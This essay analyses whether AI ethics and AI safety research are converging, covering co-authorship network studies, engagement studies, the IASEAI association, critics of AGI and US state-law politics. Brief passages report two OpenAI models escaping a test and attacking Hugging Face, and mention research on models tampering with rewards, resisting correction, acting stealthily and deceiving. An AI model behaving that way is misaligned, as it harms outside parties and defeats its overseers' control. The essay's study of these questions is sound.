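Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from general machine-learning conferences, conferences on language technology, the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and one conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "facial recognition". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to filter out, based on titles and abstracts, any paper that wasn't mainly about one of the two fields. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. In a check of 120 of the model's decisions, 109 matched one human's judgment and 113 matched another's.

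Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that come from the safety list. A paper with a score of 1 counts as purely safety, 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as "mixed". Each author's score is calculated the same way, using all their papers combined.

The keyword lists don't separate the fields cleanly. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a FAccT paper about testing loan software for racial bias could count as half safety. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but an author counts as mixed if any one of their papers contains a single keyword from the other list. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed.

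### What the 83.1% measures

Homophily is the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group. Here a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. Let S be the number of ties between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors, and C the number that cross between the groups. The study reports three figures:

- S / (S + C) = 73.5%, the share of safety authors' ties that stay within safety.
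- E / (E + C) = 68.2%, the share of ethics authors' ties that stay within ethics.
- (S + E) / (S + E + C) = 83.1%, the share of all ties that stay within a group.

The overall share of ties within a group is higher than the share for either group because each cross-group tie lowers both groups' shares but counts only once in the total. For every 100 cross-group ties, the 73.5% share for safety implies about 277 ties within safety, and the 68.2% share for ethics implies about 215 within ethics. Together, that is 492 of 592 ties, or 83.1%. If people in two groups of this size chose co-authors at random, about half of all ties would stay within a group.

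The three figures are consistent only if every author in the network is classified as either safety or ethics, yet more than half were supposed to be mixed. The same relation among the three figures holds, within rounding, for all ten sets of homophily figures in the paper, including those for a second network that links papers rather than people.

The appendix doesn't explain how the study treated authors who had written both safety and ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each of these mixed authors to one side, presumably the side that more of the author's keywords came from. Their own definitions rule out dropping the mixed authors. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Without the mixed authors, there would be no cross-group ties, and homophily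 would be 100%.

The 83.1% figure shows that people who lean towards either safety or ethics mostly write with people who lean the same way. The paper describes these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but many of them must involve people with keywords from both lists.

Some of that is also built into the method, because a paper written by two people counts toward the label each of them gets. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and two researchers share one of their three. If the shared paper is about safety, each of them ends up on the safety side unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so each has a 3 in 4 chance. The chance that they end up on the same side is (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 62.5%, well above half, even though nobody in the example prefers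 to work with their own side.

Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this effect from the comparison. This shows that 83.1% is far more than unrelated labels would produce, but not how much of it comes from people's choice of collaborators. To measure that, they would have to shuffle the papers' labels and derive the authors' labels from them. I don't expect the built-in effect to explain the whole gap, but nobody has measured it.

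If the keywords are accurate, about half of the researchers who publish repeatedly on AI ethics or AI safety have touched on both, so the two communities are unlikely to be closed off from each other. Inaccurate keywords would make both this share and the homophily figure unreliable.

The network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author, gives some support to the first reading. Homophily is lower there, at 71.2%, and safety papers have more links to ethics papers than to other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the links between the fields to a small number of bridging authors. That is possible, because prolific authors have a disproportionate effect. Someone with ten papers in each field creates 100 links between the fields and 90 within them.

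### How far apart the two groups are

The study also measures how easily chains of co-authors link safety authors to ethics authors. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the groups. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals and would collapse without them.

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Only about five percentage points therefore have anything to do with safety and ethics, and the rest comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science PhD students on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, describes a similar pattern within safety alone. In a network of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, a small group of researchers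 with several affiliations kept the field connected.

The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains running through the top 1% to zero, but it did the same with shuffled labels. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors cut the share from 88.1% to 50.8%, almost the same drop as with shuffled labels, where it fell from 86.4% to 47.5%.

The distances are better evidence of a gap. The table shows the share of pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

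| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected, about a fifth fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be connected than an ethics author and a safety author, so part of the apparent distance between the fields is distance within ethics, whose researchers seem to work in more scattered groups. The separation between the fields is real among close colleagues but fades further out. Cross-group pairs are the least connected only at three steps, and by seven steps they don't differ significantly from pairs within a group.

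The researchers in the sample may also not be the people who quarrelled in 2023. Only 21% of the papers came from FAccT and AIES, while a third came from language technology conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly for lack of peer review, but much safety research appears only as preprints. Their safety group probably includes many academics who study how to stop chatbots from breaking their rules and fewer people who write about extinction.

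The study's biggest limitation for judging whether the divide narrowed is that it pools all six years. About half of its papers date from 2023 or earlier. If half of the ties came from each period, the pooled figure would be 83% whether homophily fell from 90% to 76% or rose from 76% to 90%. The study therefore shows that the two groups were partly separate over the whole period, but not whether they were moving together or apart.

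### How papers treat the other field

Measuring co-authorship misses much of the contact between the fields, because researchers can disagree in print without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead studied what researchers in each field write about the other. The latest version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, divided almost equally between ethics and safety.

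A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, whether to praise or to attack them. "Integration" measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. High and low scores combine into four modes:

- **Disengagement** is low on both. The paper doesn't discuss the other field or combine its concerns with its own.
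- **Compartmentalized coexistence** is high on integration only. The paper deals with both sets of concerns but avoids the disagreements between them.
- **Radical confrontation** is high on engagement only. The paper takes on the other field mainly to discredit it.
- **Critical bridging** is high on both. The paper faces the disagreements and looks for work the fields could do together.

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The remaining 163 divide as follows.

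| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is weaker evidence of a deep divide than it appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal or withdrawal, but the scoring gives the same label to any paper that had no reason to mention the other field. For example, a researcher who invents a better way to audit loan software has no need to discuss loss of control. Shared subjects don't count as engagement either, so an ethics paper about the training methods that safety researchers use would still get the lowest score unless it discussed safety as a field. Nobody can say whether 95.4% is unusual without knowing how often papers discuss the other field when researchers in the two fields get on well, as in computer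 vision and robotics.

Among the papers that engaged with the other field, 37% of those from ethics were confrontational, compared with 7% of those from safety. This matches Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethics. It doesn't show that safety researchers are more generous, because people who think another field is taking their attention and funding have a reason to object in print, while people in the field that is gaining can ignore the complaint. The study also leaves out blogs and social media, where safety advocates may be less polite than in their papers.

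Safety papers also draw more on ethics than ethics papers draw on safety. Even among disengaged papers, 28% of the risks and remedies in safety papers were from the study's ethics list, while 17% of those in ethics papers were from its safety list.

The counts for the rare modes are uncertain. In a human check of 272 papers, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, up from 0.48 and 0.38 earlier in the process. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are respectable, but small errors matter when one category is so large. If the model wrongly classed 2% of the disengaged papers, another 68 would belong in the other three modes, raising their total from 163 to 231.

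### The problems both fields study

Much of the study concerns problems the two fields share, whether or not they discuss each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risks they address and found seven areas of overlap: explaining what AI systems do, specifying what they are for, the quality of benchmarks, weak governance, transparency about data, changes in the data a system encounters, and malicious use.

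Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. When software refuses someone a loan, ethics researchers want an explanation that the applicant can understand and act on. Safety researchers who study explanation more often want to see what is happening inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. A technique that identifies which parts of a network produced the refusal might satisfy them but be useless to the applicant. Similarly, when a system's users change, safety researchers mostly worry that it will make more mistakes, while ethics researchers mostly worry that the mistakes will fall more heavily on some groups.

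Malicious use is one area where ethics research has begun to move towards safety. Most papers on it date from 2024 onwards, and some deal with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. These topics are still rare. In the study's annotations of ethics risks, jailbreaking and cyberattacks appear 7 times and impersonation, including deepfakes, 12 times, compared with 843 times for bias in automated decisions.

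In the same annotations, emotional dependence on AI appears only 17 times, and psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI 5 times. These are among the societal harms that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute have studied most closely. Safety bodies that took up emotional dependence but left out discrimination were therefore taking up a subject that ethics researchers had barely covered, rather than the main concern of ethics research. The small counts are approximate because one of the study's two authors did this annotation alone, from titles and abstracts, but they are too far below 843 for that to matter.

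Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, the most common theme was whether tests of AI show what people claim they show. About three-quarters of the papers from each side raised it. On the ethics side, for example, one paper criticized many benchmarks for lacking a definition of what they measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined supposed lie detectors for language models and found that the detectors might be responding to whether a sentence contains a negative rather than whether it is true. Similar doubts about testing motivated Google DeepMind's three-layer framework. Researchers from both fields could work on this problem without first agreeing about the risk of extinction.

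The two fields have made less progress on combining methods. Papers that engaged with the other field were more likely than papers that did not to treat discrimination as a risk (42–50%, compared with 35%) but less likely to offer techniques for reducing it (18–25%, compared with 30%). The individual differences are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they fit a wider pattern in the study, in which papers that engage with the other field favour values and governance over engineering.

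Public oversight is another missed opportunity to connect the fields. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge them discussed oversight measures such as independent audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics did. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discussed them, so some of the ethics researchers most hostile to AI safety share an interest with safety researchers who want to bridge the fields.

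### Whether safety was ever only about extinction

An earlier review by the same pair, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gives more support to the view that the divide is overstated. They argue that people have come to see AI safety as being about existential risk, although most of the research is not. They worry that this perception puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist all safety measures.

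To test the idea, the researchers searched two academic databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works and discarded those that gave no safety reason for the research or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with work on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

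The review's method favours this result. Searching for "robust" brings in many ordinary engineering papers, and the review covers few preprints and no forum posts, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps in coverage. They still show that many researchers who describe their work as making AI safe are not working on extinction risk, so critics who equate AI safety with that work are wrong about those researchers.

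Safety research does not necessarily overlap with ethics, even when it is not about superintelligence. Making a classifier cope with mislabelled pictures, for example, has little to do with either superintelligence or discrimination. The review does find papers on privacy, accountability and the opacity of AI systems, which ethics researchers also study, but it mainly compares AI safety with older kinds of safety engineering, such as aviation.

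The review's search closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it covers the field before and during the dispute. It can support the claim that the divide was always overstated, but it cannot show whether the divide has since narrowed. The two studies are also not independent, because the review's 383 papers make up about a fifth of the safety papers in the later study.

### Whether the papers are becoming more alike

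The most direct evidence of change is a chart in the supplement to the 2026 study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each year, they compared every ethics paper with every safety paper and averaged the similarity scores. The average rose over time.

They also compared each year's safety papers with the average ethics paper from all years, and each year's ethics papers with the average safety paper. Safety papers moved towards ethics more than ethics papers moved towards safety, as one would expect if sociotechnical ideas were spreading into safety research.

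There are other possible explanations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which may make all scientific prose sound alike. Both fields have also turned to studying large language models since ChatGPT appeared. An abstract about stereotypes in chatbots shares more vocabulary with one about deception in chatbots than a paper on facial recognition did with one on simulated robots, even if the two groups of researchers disagree as much as before.

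The mix of safety papers may also have changed. The study took some from the earlier review, whose database search ended in 2023, and most from the websites of laboratories and research groups, several of which work on policy. If the policy groups account for more of the recent papers, the average safety paper would sound more like an ethics paper even if no safety researcher had changed subject. The chart is also from a set that the pair used for exploration and considered too coarse for detailed conclusions. They don't say how large the rise was or how much of it came after 2023.

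The study also does not use "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category, because it is unclear what the term means in practice or how such work differs from other safety research. The term is vague, but a study that divides all papers into ethics and safety can't show whether a third kind of research is developing between them.

### What a before-and-after test would need

A proper test would compare the same measures before and after 2023, using the same conferences, laboratories and rules for including papers. Researchers would also have to decide who belongs to which community without relying on the papers they are trying to explain. For example, they could define the ethics group as people who had published at FAccT or AIES by the end of 2022 and the safety group as people who belonged to safety organisations at that date, and then examine whom members of each group wrote with afterwards.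 Co-authors would then not be given the same label just because they share a paper.

Following the same people matters because both fields have grown quickly. The number of papers in the network study rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Newcomers who never took a side could narrow the average distance between the fields even if the people who quarrelled in 2023 never reconciled.

Growth also makes it misleading to compare raw homophily between years. If two groups are equal in size, random collaboration would produce 50% of ties between members of the same group. If one group grows to 90% of all authors, that share would rise to (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%, even though nobody has become more insular. Each year's figure should therefore be compared with the level expected by chance in that year.

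The test would also need a comparison with other fields. If ethics and safety papers became more similar to each other after 2023, but each also became just as similar to papers on machine translation, the cause would be a change in AI research as a whole. Human readers who didn't know the papers' dates could check a sample for changes in subject, which fashions in vocabulary would be less likely to distort. Sociotechnical work should stay in the data with its own label so that others can see the results with and without it.

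A test of whether the divide narrowed should include both co-authorship and citations, since researchers can learn from a field without working with anyone in it. A comment on *What holds AI safety together?* recommends adding citation data to that paper's network, and warns that the choice of papers shapes the conclusions. The reasons for a citation also matter. The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and a simple count would have recorded a link between the fields even though the paper's authors were denouncing the letter.

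Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered papers, including 2,115 papers from 2020 to 2022 and 3,146 from 2024 and 2025. Calculating homophily separately for the two periods, with papers' labels shuffled instead of authors', would give a first estimate of whether collaboration between AI ethics and AI safety researchers has become more common at these conferences. It would still miss preprints and the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because those papers were not yet available when the pair collected their data.

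## A joint association, and critics who reject a merger

Since 2024 the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to bring both fields into one organisation. CDAC Network, a humanitarian body and IASEAI member, traces the association's origins to after the Bletchley summit, when momentum towards international cooperation on AI was stalling. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Safety Report, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. It promotes research on provably safe and ethical AI, and wants governments to pass enforceable rules rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

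The association's stated mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". This goal fits Russell's long-standing wish for mathematical proofs of safety. Fairness is harder to guarantee because software usually can't satisfy every definition of it at once, so somebody has to choose between them first.

Some of the people who quarrelled in 2023 now work together in the association. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and Gebru and criticised the pause letter, sits on its council. So do Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Another council member, Helen McElhinney, chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

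Some of the association's money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, recommended grants of $1.85 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and $1.95 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). Both were for general support, so the association can spend the money on fairness. But it may still be careful not to annoy the institute if it needs its grant renewed.

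### Shared conferences and separate tracks

The first conference took place in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists the journalist Maria Ressa, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. At least one panel addressed questions from both fields. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh moderated a discussion of existential risk and of who decides when AI is "safe enough". The panellists included Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk.

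Evi Micha's talk at the same conference is a better example of integration, because it addresses both concerns with the same mathematics. When developers train chatbots on people's preferences, they often use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a single score for each answer. Micha treated this as an election and asked whether the formula satisfies basic principles of fair voting, such as the principle that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher. The formula can violate such principles, and Micha presented new rules for combining preferences. This work is relevant both to safety researchers, who need the scores to reflect what people want, and to ethics researchers, who ask whose preferences count.

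Attendees left the conference with different impressions. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* describes bias as a hot topic. Some people thought it was impossible to remove, while the philosopher Derek Leben proposed combining several measures of fairness and ranking them by importance. Mitchell, Hinton, Bengio and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind all spoke, and Forrester reports an overwhelming consensus among them that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. However, a lobbyist for a safety group wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety.

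More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). One session, on human values and social norms, looks like an ethics track. The speakers named in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* came from bodies concerned with rights, democracy and ethics. A workshop called AIMII covered manipulation and information integrity, which both fields study.

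The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 papers from 2026, printed in order of the first author's surname. The table classifies the 25 papers from Li to Scher based on their titles. Surname order is unrelated to subject, so these papers should be fairly typical of the rest.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy, rights or the environment | 7 | Whether AI companies' environmental policies match their actual impact |
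| Safeguards, deception or policy for advanced AI | 5 | Tests of whether models can act stealthily |
| Reliability of cars, robots and medical software | 4 | A simulator of rare driving situations |
| AI in its human or institutional setting | 6 | How to judge a chatbot's replies to users with psychosis |
| Other social and political questions | 3 | A review of 775 data centres outside the United States |

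Neither field dominates, which is unusual. The same volume has one paper on bias in images and text and another that proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The six papers on AI in its setting come closest to sociotechnical safety. One argues that safety tests should account for cascading effects.

But publishing in the same volume takes much less cooperation than writing a paper together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the network study of ethics and safety authors, appears in the same proceedings and complains that calls for papers, including the association's own, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. In it, Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Mixed reviewing may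 matter most, because a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher who each submit to their own track never have to persuade anyone from the other.

### Critics of the whole project

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI, which many safety researchers want to make safe. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), they ask why so many organisations assume that somebody should build AGI. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who don't exist yet).

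Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability.

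Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test software built to find tumours in X-rays by running it on X-rays, but nobody can list everything an all-purpose system is for, so nobody can test it properly. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more concerned with hype. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term for a jumble of technologies and call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, people who promise utopia and people who predict extinction make the same mistake of exaggerating what the machines can do. They encourage readers to ask what a company is automating and who benefits, and to refuse or ridicule the product if the answers are bad.

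One American case shows why it matters who benefits. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association announced it would close its helpline, soon after the staff voted to unionise. It then had to withdraw a chatbot that had given users dieting advice.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues kept up this kind of criticism in 2026 when they refused to discuss hypothetical future inventions.

### Which of their claims AI progress has tested

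Bender's best-known claim about the technology is that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. She and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with an imaginary clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. By studying the messages, the octopus learns to imitate one islander well enough to chat with the other. When a bear attacks the second islander, she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

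Bender and Koller tried similar pleas on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless answers. Today's chatbots answer them sensibly. Bender can still say that only the reader gives the words meaning, but the example no longer shows the practical failure it was meant to show. GPT-6 Astra can hack systems, and whether it understands them makes little difference to their owners.

The dismissal of loss of control is also harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Since Bender wrote of fantasies that year, two of OpenAI's models have attacked Hugging Face, the company that Mitchell and Luccioni represent on the association's council. This shows that models can act against real targets in ways their makers did not intend, though it doesn't prove that extinction is likely.

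Gebru and Torres's engineering argument has held up much better. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and many safety researchers would agree with the critics that nobody can yet show that a general system is safe. But Gebru and Torres would stop trying to build such systems, while many safety researchers work on better tests.

Benchmarks and hacking incidents can't settle claims about motives and power. If anything, progress in AI strengthens the complaint about power. A helpline chatbot that gives excellent advice would make it easier to lay off the people who answer the phones, and its owner would gain influence over more vulnerable people. Progress does weaken the idea that AI is a con, because a company that replaces its staff with a machine that works isn't fooling its customers.

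### Replies from the safety side

Hinton replied to the "autocomplete" criticism in his talk at the 2025 conference. He argued that language models adjust the meaning of each word to its context, much as people do, and that human memory also rebuilds the past instead of retrieving a stored copy. He was more frightened by how fast AI systems can share knowledge. People pass it on slowly, in conversation, while copies of an AI system can share trillions of bits almost at once. His comparison with memory is only an analogy, and Bender would reject it. His point about copying doesn't depend on the analogy, because copies can share a hacking technique whether or not they understand it.

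Critics usually reply that Gebru and Torres lump together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, made this case in the magazine Asterisk in 2024. Nate Soares, for example, comes out of the movements in the TESCREAL acronym but wants to prevent superintelligence from being built, so an account of why companies pursue AGI explains little about people like him.

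The history also can't show whether a risk is real. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical idea of correlation, but that doesn't invalidate the results of fairness researchers who use correlations to expose discrimination.

The critics' point about money is harder to answer. *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, estimates that AI safety received $110–130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. A field that depends so heavily on one funder may well drift towards that funder's ideas. That is a good reason to want other people to pay for some of the research, though it doesn't make the research false.

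Ethics research has since attracted large sums too. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition focused on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The coalition will spend the money over five years, an average of $100 million a year. That is less than the $130 million or more that bradleclerc expected Open Philanthropy to grant in 2025, in a post that describes the full $500 million as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety.

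### Whether ethics proposals are too vague to build

People on the safety side have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". They say engineers can't do much with a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" unless they are told what the model should do differently. Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2023) is often cited for this, but it doesn't come from the safety camp. Munn was criticising the lists of principles that companies and governments publish, and wanted more attention to injustice.

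The complaint is fair about many such lists, but not about much of what FAccT publishes. A limit on the difference in error rates between two groups is as precise as anything in alignment research, and "human values", which safety researchers want AI to follow, is no more exact than "justice". Some ethics proposals are also specific even though no engineer could train a model to satisfy them, such as a rule that lenders must give rejected applicants a reason and a human to appeal to.

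Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would help answer the complaint. To pass, a model would have to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and also treat groups of people equally. Testing both together would expose conflicts that separate tests miss. For example, a model might become harder to trick by refusing more questions about religion, and the extra refusals might mostly affect Muslims.

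### The case for staying separate

Some people think the two communities should cooperate less than the association hopes, or at least keep their own institutions. One reason is that a merger could hide disagreements. Suppose a merged organisation declares that companies must test models before release. Everyone could sign that, but a safety researcher might see the tests as protection against a dangerous model, whereas Gebru and others, as bradleclerc describes their position, think such tests give companies a certificate to show while present harms continue. The joint statement would leave out the most important thing each side had to tell the government.

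Independence also matters when institutions change their priorities. The British institute's original remit covered bias, until ministers removed it with a press release. The Safety Report dropped its own coverage of bias in a footnote. Nobody at either body could do the same to FAccT, a conference with its own reviewers. If ethics researchers had moved all their work into joint institutions after 2023, they would have had far fewer independent venues for it.

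But keeping the fields separate can make it harder to fund work that draws on both. bradleclerc gives the example of studying racial bias by looking inside a language model, which would apply a safety method to an ethics problem. Safety funders may find the subject unfamiliar, and ethics funders may not know how to judge the method. bradleclerc goes too far in suggesting that such researchers barely exist, since about half of the repeat authors in the network study had used keywords from both fields. Even researchers who reject the association could accept bradleclerc's better suggestion, that ethics researchers should have their own technical tools so they can examine models without permission from AI companies or safety funders.

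The best arrangement may therefore be separate conferences with some joint projects. Roytburg and Miller's benchmark, for example, would need people from both fields to agree on a test, but not on how likely extinction is. The two fields would then work together much as economists and epidemiologists do during a pandemic, without merging.

### More than two camps

Two camps no longer describe the wider political debate very well, and perhaps never did. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier described those who feared extinction, those who wanted to fix present harms, and a third group interested mainly in business and national security. Members of this third group can disagree with both of the others, for example by opposing any rule that might slow American companies down.

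A populist movement has since emerged. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres, although somebody also threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint about corporate power is close to Bender and Hanna's, but some of them come from the political right. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the right between technology enthusiasts such as Marc Andreessen and nationalists such as Steve Bannon. micheljusten's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

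Safety groups have begun to look for allies among these people. They also have a practical reason to campaign on societal harms such as job losses, whether or not their researchers have changed their minds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

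### The fight over state laws

In 2025, both sides campaigned against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it that May as part of a large tax and spending bill. More than 100 organisations objected, including Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology and a union of workers at Google's parent company. Safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it, as did some Republicans. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

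The proposal threatened both Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the bills about catastrophic risk that legislators in California and New York were working on. The groups could therefore oppose it together without agreeing about which risks were most important. A vote on whether to fund a new team on bias or one on loss of control would have been a much harder test of the alliance.

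The alliance lasted beyond the first vote. When Republican leaders tried to revive the ban that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill, groups from both sides opposed it again, and Congress left it out. But on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so winning votes in Congress was no longer enough to protect those laws.
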